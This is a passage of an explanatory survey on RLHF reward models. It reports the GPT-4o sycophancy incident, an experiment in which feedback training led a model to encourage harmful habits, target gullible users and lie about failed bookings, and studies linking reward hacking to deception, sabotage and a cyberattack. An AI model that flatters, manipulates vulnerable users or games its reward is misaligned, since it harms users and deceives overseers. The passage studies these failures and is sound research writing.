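Which labels are wrong also matters. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the model's ability to tell good answers from bad, while swapping those on the 30% with the largest margins did much less harm. People are most likely to make mistakes on close pairs, so Wu argues that real errors may do more damage than random ones. But the experiment swapped the labels on all of these close pairs, and an uncertain rater would get about half of them right. The real damage should therefore be smaller than in the experiment, unless raters tend to make the same mistakes.

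### Whether a higher benchmark score means a better policy

Developers often choose a reward model by its benchmark score. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* to make that score more informative. It has 1,865 prompts, and about 70% are previously unpublished questions from real users, which reward models are less likely to have seen. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety and whether an answer stays on topic. In most of the test, the reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing gives 25%.

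Another part contains questions with several right answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another. This tests both the order of the scores and the size of the differences between them.

Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench. Some of the drop comes from the format rather than harder questions, because a model has to beat three bad answers at once. A model that wins 95% of separate comparisons would do this only 86% of the time if its errors were independent.

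Malik and colleagues found that the new score correlated strongly with how well a reward model works in best-of-n sampling. This is expected, because picking the best of four answers is best-of-n sampling with n equal to four. For reinforcement learning, the score helped in choosing a reward model but was not enough on its own. When the reward model and the policy came from different families of language models, the trained policy could be much worse, even if the reward model had a high score. Perhaps a reward model judges more reliably when the policy's writing resembles the text that the reward model's base model learned from.

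Reward models that scored higher on *RM-Bench* (2024) brought larger gains from best-of-n sampling in code and maths. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. A fixed set of test answers can't cover the new answers a model produces during reinforcement learning.

Later work gives more reason for caution, since the model that Zhang and colleagues fooled with nonsense had ranked first on RewardBench 2. The policies in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* also improved more than the reward models' gains on standard tests seemed to explain. A developer can use a benchmark to rule out weak reward models, but choosing among the strong ones requires training a policy on each and having people compare the results. Distinguishing a 55%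 win rate from 50% takes about 400 comparisons per pair of policies, which cost roughly $1,000 at $2.60 each.

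## User ratings as cheap feedback: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbot users often rate answers for free. ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI doesn't have to pay even the cent or two that an AI label costs. In April 2025, OpenAI used these ratings as an extra reward when it trained a new version of GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. It withdrew that version within days because the model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

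### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI published two accounts of the update. The longer, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is dated 2 May. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model wasn't behaving as they had intended, and late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

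The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it praised almost any idea and supported delusions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI trains each update with several rewards at once, which measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The result depends on their relative weights. For the April update, OpenAI combined changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory (the information ChatGPT keeps about a user) and fresher data. One of these changes added the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

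### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI knew that the new version was more sycophantic and that its training had included the new reward, but it did not know how much each change had contributed. Its "early assessment" was that each may have played a part. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account describes retraining the model with one change left out, which is how the 2017 Atari team learned which parts of its method mattered.

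In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI was more definite, writing that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also described thumbs ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models, while in the second account it called the reward based on them "additional". Willison (2025), who writes a blog about language models, took this reward to be the first such use of ratings that OpenAI had been collecting for a couple of years. Both of OpenAI's descriptions could be true if it had previously used the ratings differently, such as to choose training examples.

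The sycophancy may have had other causes. OpenAI also wanted the update to improve the model's personality, and *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, a 2026 Nature paper cited in *Pander Score* (2026), suggests that this kind of change can itself make a model more sycophantic. Sycophancy also predates the update. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes early work by Perez and colleagues, who found that larger language models more often repeat the answer a user prefers.

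### The tests that the update passed

The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety evaluations mostly tested whether a malicious user could do harm with the model's help, so they were poorly suited to detecting when the model harms a well-meaning user by agreeing with them.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of other users. The users who got it seemed to like it. But this was weak evidence, because OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs ratings as one of their measures, and the model had just been trained to earn better ratings. If it had learned to earn them by flattery, the flattery would have counted as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues had the same problem when their judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models.

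Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release checks tested for it. Its measurements were good, so it released the model despite the testers' unease. It later called this "the wrong call".

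### What a thumbs-up records

User ratings are attractive because they are plentiful and cheap. If one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users had rated one answer each week, OpenAI would have received 500,000 ratings weekly. Paying trainers for as many five-minute comparisons would cost $1.3 million at the average American trainer's wage.

However, user ratings contain different information from paid raters' comparisons. A paid rater compares two answers and can follow written instructions about what to look for, while a user sees one answer to a question that matters to them and reacts straight away. Someone who asks whether to leave their job can rate an encouraging answer highly months before they find out whether it was good advice.

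Users also choose whether to rate. Suppose 1,000 people get honest criticism of their work. Of these, 900 find it useful and 1% of them click thumbs-up, while the other 100 resent it and 10% of them click thumbs-down. The criticism gets nine thumbs-up and ten thumbs-down, although nine out of ten people found it useful.

Experiments support the idea that people can approve of answers that don't benefit them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that even one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict. Yet according to the paper's 2025 preprint, which covered 1,604 people, participants rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted that chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on those ratings would have rewarded the sycophantic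 answers despite their harmful effect.

This doesn't make the ratings worthless. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The difficulty comes when the developer adds them to a more careful signal:

$$r = (1-w)\,r_{\text{careful}} + w\,r_{\text{user}}$$

Here $r_{\text{careful}}$ is a reward learned from careful comparisons, $r_{\text{user}}$ is one learned from user ratings, and $w$ is the weight on the ratings. Suppose a user asks about a risky business plan. An honest answer scores 2.0 on the careful reward and 0 on the user reward, while a flattering answer scores 1.5 and 3.0. The last column gives the flattering answer's share after training, assuming the two answers were equally likely at first and the KL penalty has strength $\tau = 0.1$.

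| Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1% |
| 10% | 1.80 | 1.65 | 18% |
| 20% | 1.60 | 1.80 | 88% |

The careful reward scores the honest answer half a point higher, while the ratings score the flattering answer three points higher. The ranking therefore reverses once the weight on the ratings passes one-seventh, or about 14%. When the careful reward scores one answer much higher than the other, a small weight on the ratings does not change the ranking.

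The example also shows how changes that look harmless separately can do harm together. If two changes each moved a tenth of the weight to user approval, the honest answer would still win after either one alone but lose after both. This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation, though the numbers are invented and can't confirm it. Counting flattering answers would have given a warning after the first change, when their share rose from 1% to 18%.

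### Training aimed at the easiest users to please

Five months before the incident, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had tested what happens when user approval is the main reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model that had already been through safety training, and put it in four situations:

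| Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks about a harmful habit or urge | Support for it | To encourage it |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | To claim success or steer the user away from booking |
| A user wonders whether to try something risky | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
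| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Language models simulated users and rated each answer from 1 to 10. Because each answer was rated on its own, the team used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. In each round, the team labelled the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. They trained the model on these conversations, then used it to generate new ones for the next round.

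Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked about taking medication from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her on how to avoid getting caught. Training also made three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, behave much worse.

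In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The team then made the conversations about harmful habits more realistic by having most users prefer sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement of their habits, the model learned to recognise them from a description of their character and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

To see why, suppose the 2% rate encouragement +1, everyone else rates it −1, and both groups rate sound advice 0. The average rating is −0.96 if the model encourages everyone, 0 if it gives everyone sound advice, and +0.02 if it encourages only the 2%. The selection of examples may have strengthened this small incentive. The thumbs-up examples came from the top 6.25% of conversations, so the 2% could have supplied nearly a third of them if they gave the highest ratings.

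These users were described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which might have made them too easy to target. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the only clue was a favourite colour, red for the users who rewarded encouragement and blue for the others. With equal numbers of both kinds of user, the model learned to exploit the first kind even faster. In another version, all users opened with the same message, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with the exploitable users and 20% of those with the others.

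Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way. The model normally has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety data barely reduced the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. The team also used GPT-4o-mini, another language model, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about its success and instead talked users out of booking, which was harder for the filter to detect.

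Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change after training. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model's scores did not differ from the original model's. Safety data improved the scores without removing the behaviour, so a developer who relied on them could have thought the model was safer than it was.

None of these users were real, and some of the situations were contrived, since the booking tool always failed and risky choices always turned out pleasantly. The experiment shows that a model will learn to identify and exploit such users if their ratings reward it, but not how common such users are. It also gave user approval far more influence than OpenAI probably did, since OpenAI combined the ratings with other rewards. The GPT-4o update's sycophancy was widespread enough for staff and users to notice within a weekend, but behaviour directed at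 2% of users might have lasted much longer.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI kept collecting ratings. In April it said it would change how it used feedback, giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. In May it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let some users try updates early, and give more weight to its expert testers. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good.

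OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as part of the reward when training GPT-5, which was released that August. In the earlier example, subtracting 0.3 from the flattering answer's reward would put the honest answer ahead again at a weight of 20%.

On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, compared with 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early tests with real users, the fast model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. These are large improvements, but OpenAI doesn't explain how the scoring in training differed from the scoring in the tests. If both methods missed the same subtle forms of flattery, the true improvement would be smaller.

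OpenAI had studied users' emotional reliance on the chatbot before the incident but had not included it in its release checks. It later began testing for this reliance, and reported that the fast version of GPT-5.1 did slightly worse on the test than the October 2025 version of GPT-5.

### How agreeable models still are

In an outside study of sycophancy published in 2026, Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with people who answered the same requests for personal advice, and reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. This seems to mean percentage points, because The Decoder reported that people affirmed the user 39% of the time and the least agreeable model did so 77% of the time. A rate 49% above the human one would be only 58%, lower than that of any model. The Jerusalem Post reported that the models also sided with the user in 51% of moral dilemmas where people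 had not.

Some of the human answers came from Reddit, where strangers may be blunter than a friend or counsellor, so part of the gap may reflect the choice of comparison. The results are also older than their publication date suggests, because the preprint appeared in October 2025 and already covered 11 models. They probably don't describe models released in 2026. They also don't contradict OpenAI's figures, because a model can be much less sycophantic than GPT-4o and still agree with users more often than people do.

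A test's results depend heavily on which kind of agreement it measures. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three benchmarks, which respectively count how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, repeats the user's opinions, and protects the user's self-image. A model that keeps its correct answer to a sum when the user objects may still assure the same user that they were right to quit their job.

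## The dispute over whether fragility is only a demand for more labels

When a policy exploits a flaw in its reward model, a developer can pay people to judge the new outputs and then retrain the reward model. If this always works, a fragile reward model makes training more expensive but doesn't make the resulting system unsafe. Two researchers argued about this in 2023, and later experiments are relevant to most of their disagreements.

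### Why alignment methods might inherit the fragility

Adam Gleave, who had tested active learning with Geoffrey Irving, set out one side of the dispute in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a research agenda for the nonprofit FAR.AI. Most plans for aligning an AI system, or getting it to pursue what people want, use a second system to help train or check it. The agenda calls this second system a helper, which in RLHF is the reward model.

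The argument starts from the claim that machine learning systems are easy to exploit once someone searches for their mistakes. To FAR.AI's knowledge, no system that did a non-trivial task had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. Even systems that are very good at their task can be exploited. The Go program KataGo plays at a superhuman level, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an opponent that beat it in more than 97% of games by tricking it into serious blunders. The opponent didn't play Go well, and training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

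In RLHF, the policy can exploit the reward model without an outside attacker, because it earns a higher score whenever it finds an output that the reward model overrates. In the agenda's words, "exploiting the helper" (the reward model here) "is part of the training objective of the main system". The agenda therefore rated the risk of exploitation high for RLHF and for scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work too difficult to judge unaided. It rated the risk low to medium for imitation learning, where the policy copies demonstrations and gains little by fooling a helper.

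These ratings are subjective, and so are the agenda's odds of a solution. It gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms society, 45% that they would solve it afterwards, and 35% that they never would. It set a low standard for a solution, requiring only that nobody could practically exploit such systems to cause a catastrophe.

### Correcting each exploit as it appears

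The main reply in the comments came from someone Gleave addressed as Ryan, apparently Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He argued that with online feedback, a fragile reward model only increases the number of labels a developer needs. When the policy exploits a flaw in the reward model, the exploit shows up in the outputs that people judge. They mark it down, and the reward model learns to score it lower. The policy may then find another flaw, which people also correct. A more robust reward model would need fewer of these corrections, so on this view poor robustness is the same as poor label efficiency.

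In Greenblatt's argument, the reward model only has to be right about outputs close to those of the current policy, not about every input. Suppose a reward model gives extra points for every added word, and the policy's answers grow from 150 words to 170 before people label them again. If the raters dislike the padding, the reward model learns that 170 words is too long. It may still overrate answers of 2,000 words, but the policy never produces answers that long.

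The Atari experiments fit this account, since Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. These failures don't contradict Greenblatt, because his argument doesn't require a reusable reward model. Google DeepMind's tenfold saving in labels also came partly from labelling the policy's current outputs, although a simulator supplied those labels.

The argument depends on the policy being unable to fool the people who judge it. Greenblatt acknowledged this but treated it as a different problem, and it has turned out to be a serious one. OpenAI's raters in 2019 rewarded copied sentences, and ChatGPT's users seemed to like the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. In both cases, more feedback of the same kind would have made the fault worse. These cases are a reason to worry more about people's mistakes than about the reward model's, but they also suggest a limit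 to what online feedback can correct.

Greenblatt also thought that DPO, then a new method, should remove the robustness concern from ordinary RLHF altogether because it has no separate reward model. Gleave suspected that DPO only made the problem implicit, because its formula comes from the same KL-penalised objective and should give the policy similar incentives. Greenblatt's point has some force, since DPO trains only on answers in the labelled pairs and so doesn't search for new answers that a reward model overrates. Gleave's does too, because the policy still has to generalise from those pairs to answers that nobody compared, and it can do so wrongly.

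### How fast the number of labels could grow

Gleave agreed that enough rounds of correction would probably produce an accurate reward model, but he thought the number of labels might grow exponentially instead of linearly. Suppose a reward model overrates 20 features of an answer, such as flattery or long lists. If one label per feature teaches it to ignore that feature everywhere, 20 labels are enough. If people have to correct every combination of features separately, they need $2^{20}$ labels, or just over a million. At $2.60 each, the labels would cost $52 in the first case and $2.7 million in the second.

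Greenblatt saw no sign of such a problem. RLHF was commercially popular, and as far as he knew, larger models needed fewer labels, so he asked why that trend should reverse. Gleave replied that the known successes might be a biased sample, because people mostly hear about the tasks on which RLHF works. A pretrained model already represents many of those tasks, so a few labels can be enough to identify the right one. A model might need far more reinforcement learning to do something better than any person in its training data, and people might not supply labels fast enough to keep up.

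Later results are mixed. When Bukharin and colleagues trained reward models on about 1,000 adversarial answers, their attack stopped working after two rounds, so those corrections seem to have generalised well. In Go, however, the core weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. The Go result is weaker evidence about RLHF, because the attackers could keep searching against a fixed opponent, while Greenblatt assumed only a little optimisation between corrections.

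The formula that Aouad and colleagues proposed gives some support to the fear that the number of labels needed grows exponentially. If the achievable gain rises in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, doubling the gain requires raising $M$ to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion. But they studied labels collected in advance on answers from a fixed policy. With online labeling, the answers being compared keep getting better, so the formula may greatly overestimate how many comparisons are needed.

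Gleave also worried that a policy could exploit its reward model faster than people could correct it. A developer can always pause training until the raters catch up, so the risk depends on how much delay the developer will accept. The KL penalty also slows the policy down, and Gleave named it as the main reason RLHF might not need a robust reward model.

There may be better ways to slow exploitation. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, tracked the main directions in which training changed a model's parameters. These directions shifted much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. They then restricted each update to directions taken from a clean reference. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, this delayed the exploitation of shortcuts and better preserved performance on the real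 task. It didn't rule out exploitation, but the delay gives anyone checking the policy's outputs more time to notice.

It is also unclear whether larger models alone will solve the problem. In a later talk, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave asked whether the first models capable of serious large-scale harm would still be vulnerable to fairly simple attacks, and called the answer "far from obvious". Researchers had written some 10,000 papers on such attacks without finding a solution. But he also noted that more computing and data had solved other problems after a decade of research had failed to.

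### Whether a brief exploit does lasting harm

Gleave's central concern in the first exchange was that an exploit might do lasting damage before people corrected it. Without such damage, the dispute would be only about the cost of labels. If a reward model rewards bad behaviour for a while, training may build up a part of the policy that works against the developer's interests. Later corrections could remove that part, or they could train it to escape detection.

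Greenblatt expected these failures to be benign, at worst making the system somewhat less useful. He argued that even a policy that isn't clever can exploit a reward model, so the problem should appear early, and companies would have a strong commercial reason to fix it. He also saw no reason why occasionally training a model towards odd, high-scoring outputs would greatly affect how it behaves elsewhere.

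The FAR.AI agenda contains an example of a harmless exploit. A self-driving car gets 1 point for reaching its destination, 3 points for circling the block whenever it sees certain stickers on road signs, and −10 for crashing. Someone can waste the passenger's time by putting these stickers on signs, but the car still has an incentive not to crash. The harm an exploit does therefore depends on which mistakes the reward model makes, as well as how many.

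The two researchers resumed the argument in the comments on a July 2023 post about the Go attack, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, by Gleave, McLean and colleagues. By then Gleave mostly agreed that in ordinary RLHF with repeated human feedback, fragility amounts to a need for more labels. At worst, he wrote, the policy would move from one exploit to the next, which would make it useless but probably not very dangerous. He now thought there might or might not be lasting harm, and said the question wasn't central to his view.

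Two years later, an experiment at Anthropic made lasting harm look more plausible. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it on real programming tasks. Models that learned to cheat this way could also start to deceive and sabotage, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that exploiting a reward has little effect on behaviour elsewhere.

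But the flawed rewards in this study, published in November 2025, were coding tests, not learned reward models. Greenblatt's argument depends on a rater who can mark an exploit down the next time it appears, and a coding test has no such rater. He and Gleave also used the term "reward hacking" differently: Gleave meant exploiting a learned reward model, while Greenblatt mainly meant tampering with an outcome-based reward, for instance by interfering with a sensor. Cheating on a coding test is closer to such tampering than to the failure Greenblatt had called benign.

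The harm also seems to depend on how the training prompt describes the exploit. According to the headline of The Decoder's report, strict instructions not to cheat made sabotage and lying more likely. A model rewarded for cheating despite a ban may learn to ignore instructions as well as to cheat. If so, rewarding an odd output that the reward model overrates should do less harm than rewarding a cheat that breaks an explicit rule.

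A later Anthropic project also linked reward hacking to serious misbehaviour. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues report that the version of their model from before it learned reward hacking never carried out an unauthorised cyberattack. They call reward hacking a plausible cause of the misalignment. They also write that reward hacking is very hard to eliminate from large amounts of reinforcement learning, and that this will probably get harder as models improve. That counts against the expectation that commercial pressure would fix the problem early. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* likewise treats reward hacking as more than a collection of local bugs, partly because language models can reason about how developers evaluate them.

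### Rolling the policy back

If even a brief exploit can do lasting harm, a developer would want the final policy never to have gained from one. Gleave proposed a way to get close to this:

1. Save the policy, then train it for a while against the current reward model.
2. Have people judge the outputs of the newly trained policy.
3. Update the reward model with their labels.
4. Discard the newly trained policy, return to the saved one and train it against the updated reward model.

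The developer can do this once per stage of training, or repeat it until people approve of the result. The discarded policies reveal the reward model's mistakes, but the policy the developer keeps doesn't learn from the mistakes that people caught. According to the FAR.AI agenda, the reward model then only has to avoid rewarding the same exploit repeatedly. A developer can also compare the policies trained before and after an update, since a large difference may indicate an exploit.

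Gleave expected this to take many more labels than ordinary RLHF. He suggested measuring how much slower it is to estimate the "robustness tax", the extra effort needed to train safely with fragile reward models. Suppose training has 100 stages with 200 labels each, and half of all attempts at a stage contain an exploit. If people approve every clean attempt and notice 90% of the exploits, they approve 55% of attempts, so each stage takes 1.8 attempts on average.

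| | Labels | Cost at $2.60 each | Stages that reward an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online training | 20,000 | $52,000 | 50 |
| Repeating each stage until people approve | 36,000 | $95,000 | 9 |

The numbers are invented, but they show a limit of the method. Rolling back removes only the exploits that people notice, so the ones that remain are the hardest to notice. If the raters missed half of all exploits instead of a tenth, about 33 stages would still reward an exploit.

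Greenblatt asked which safety property the extra labels would provide, because he saw none that mattered except label efficiency. If exploits have no lasting effect after correction, he is right and rolling back wastes labels. The Anthropic results make the proposal more attractive than it was in 2023.

Nobody appears to have measured the robustness tax directly. The closest evidence comes from Google DeepMind's work on online feedback, in which reverting to an earlier policy prevented a collapse but worked less well than the affirmative nudge.

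### Work that people can't judge

Greenblatt thought a similar argument applied to scalable oversight, but Gleave disagreed. Online correction works because a person can recognise an exploit that fools the reward model. If the work is too complex for people to judge, they can't supply the correction, however many labels the developer buys.

He also offered what he saw as the best argument for the other side, which is that scalable oversight already has to handle many cases in which a person would say "I don't know". A helper could give that answer to any suspicious input and leave the oversight process to resolve it. Recognising an attack is still hard, but it may be easier than judging the attacked input correctly. Some later results support this. Disagreement between reward models helped flag Bukharin and colleagues' adversarial answers, and the ETH Zurich classifier recognised most reworded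 ones. But a policy in training can find exploits unlike any a detector has learned from.

The two also disagreed about what companies would do if good labels became too scarce. Greenblatt argued that if label efficiency were a serious problem, companies would already be replacing some RLHF with training on cheaper signals, such as automated checks of outcomes, and he saw no sign of this. Gleave expected strong economic pressure to use less reliable substitutes on any task where RLHF struggled. Developers have since trained reasoning models extensively on answers that a program can check. For mathematics and code, a program is often cheaper and more accurate than a learned reward model, so this shift doesn't prove that labels were too scarce. But much reinforcement learning now happens without a person judging the outputs, so Greenblatt's reassurance about online human feedback applies to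 a smaller share of training than in 2023.
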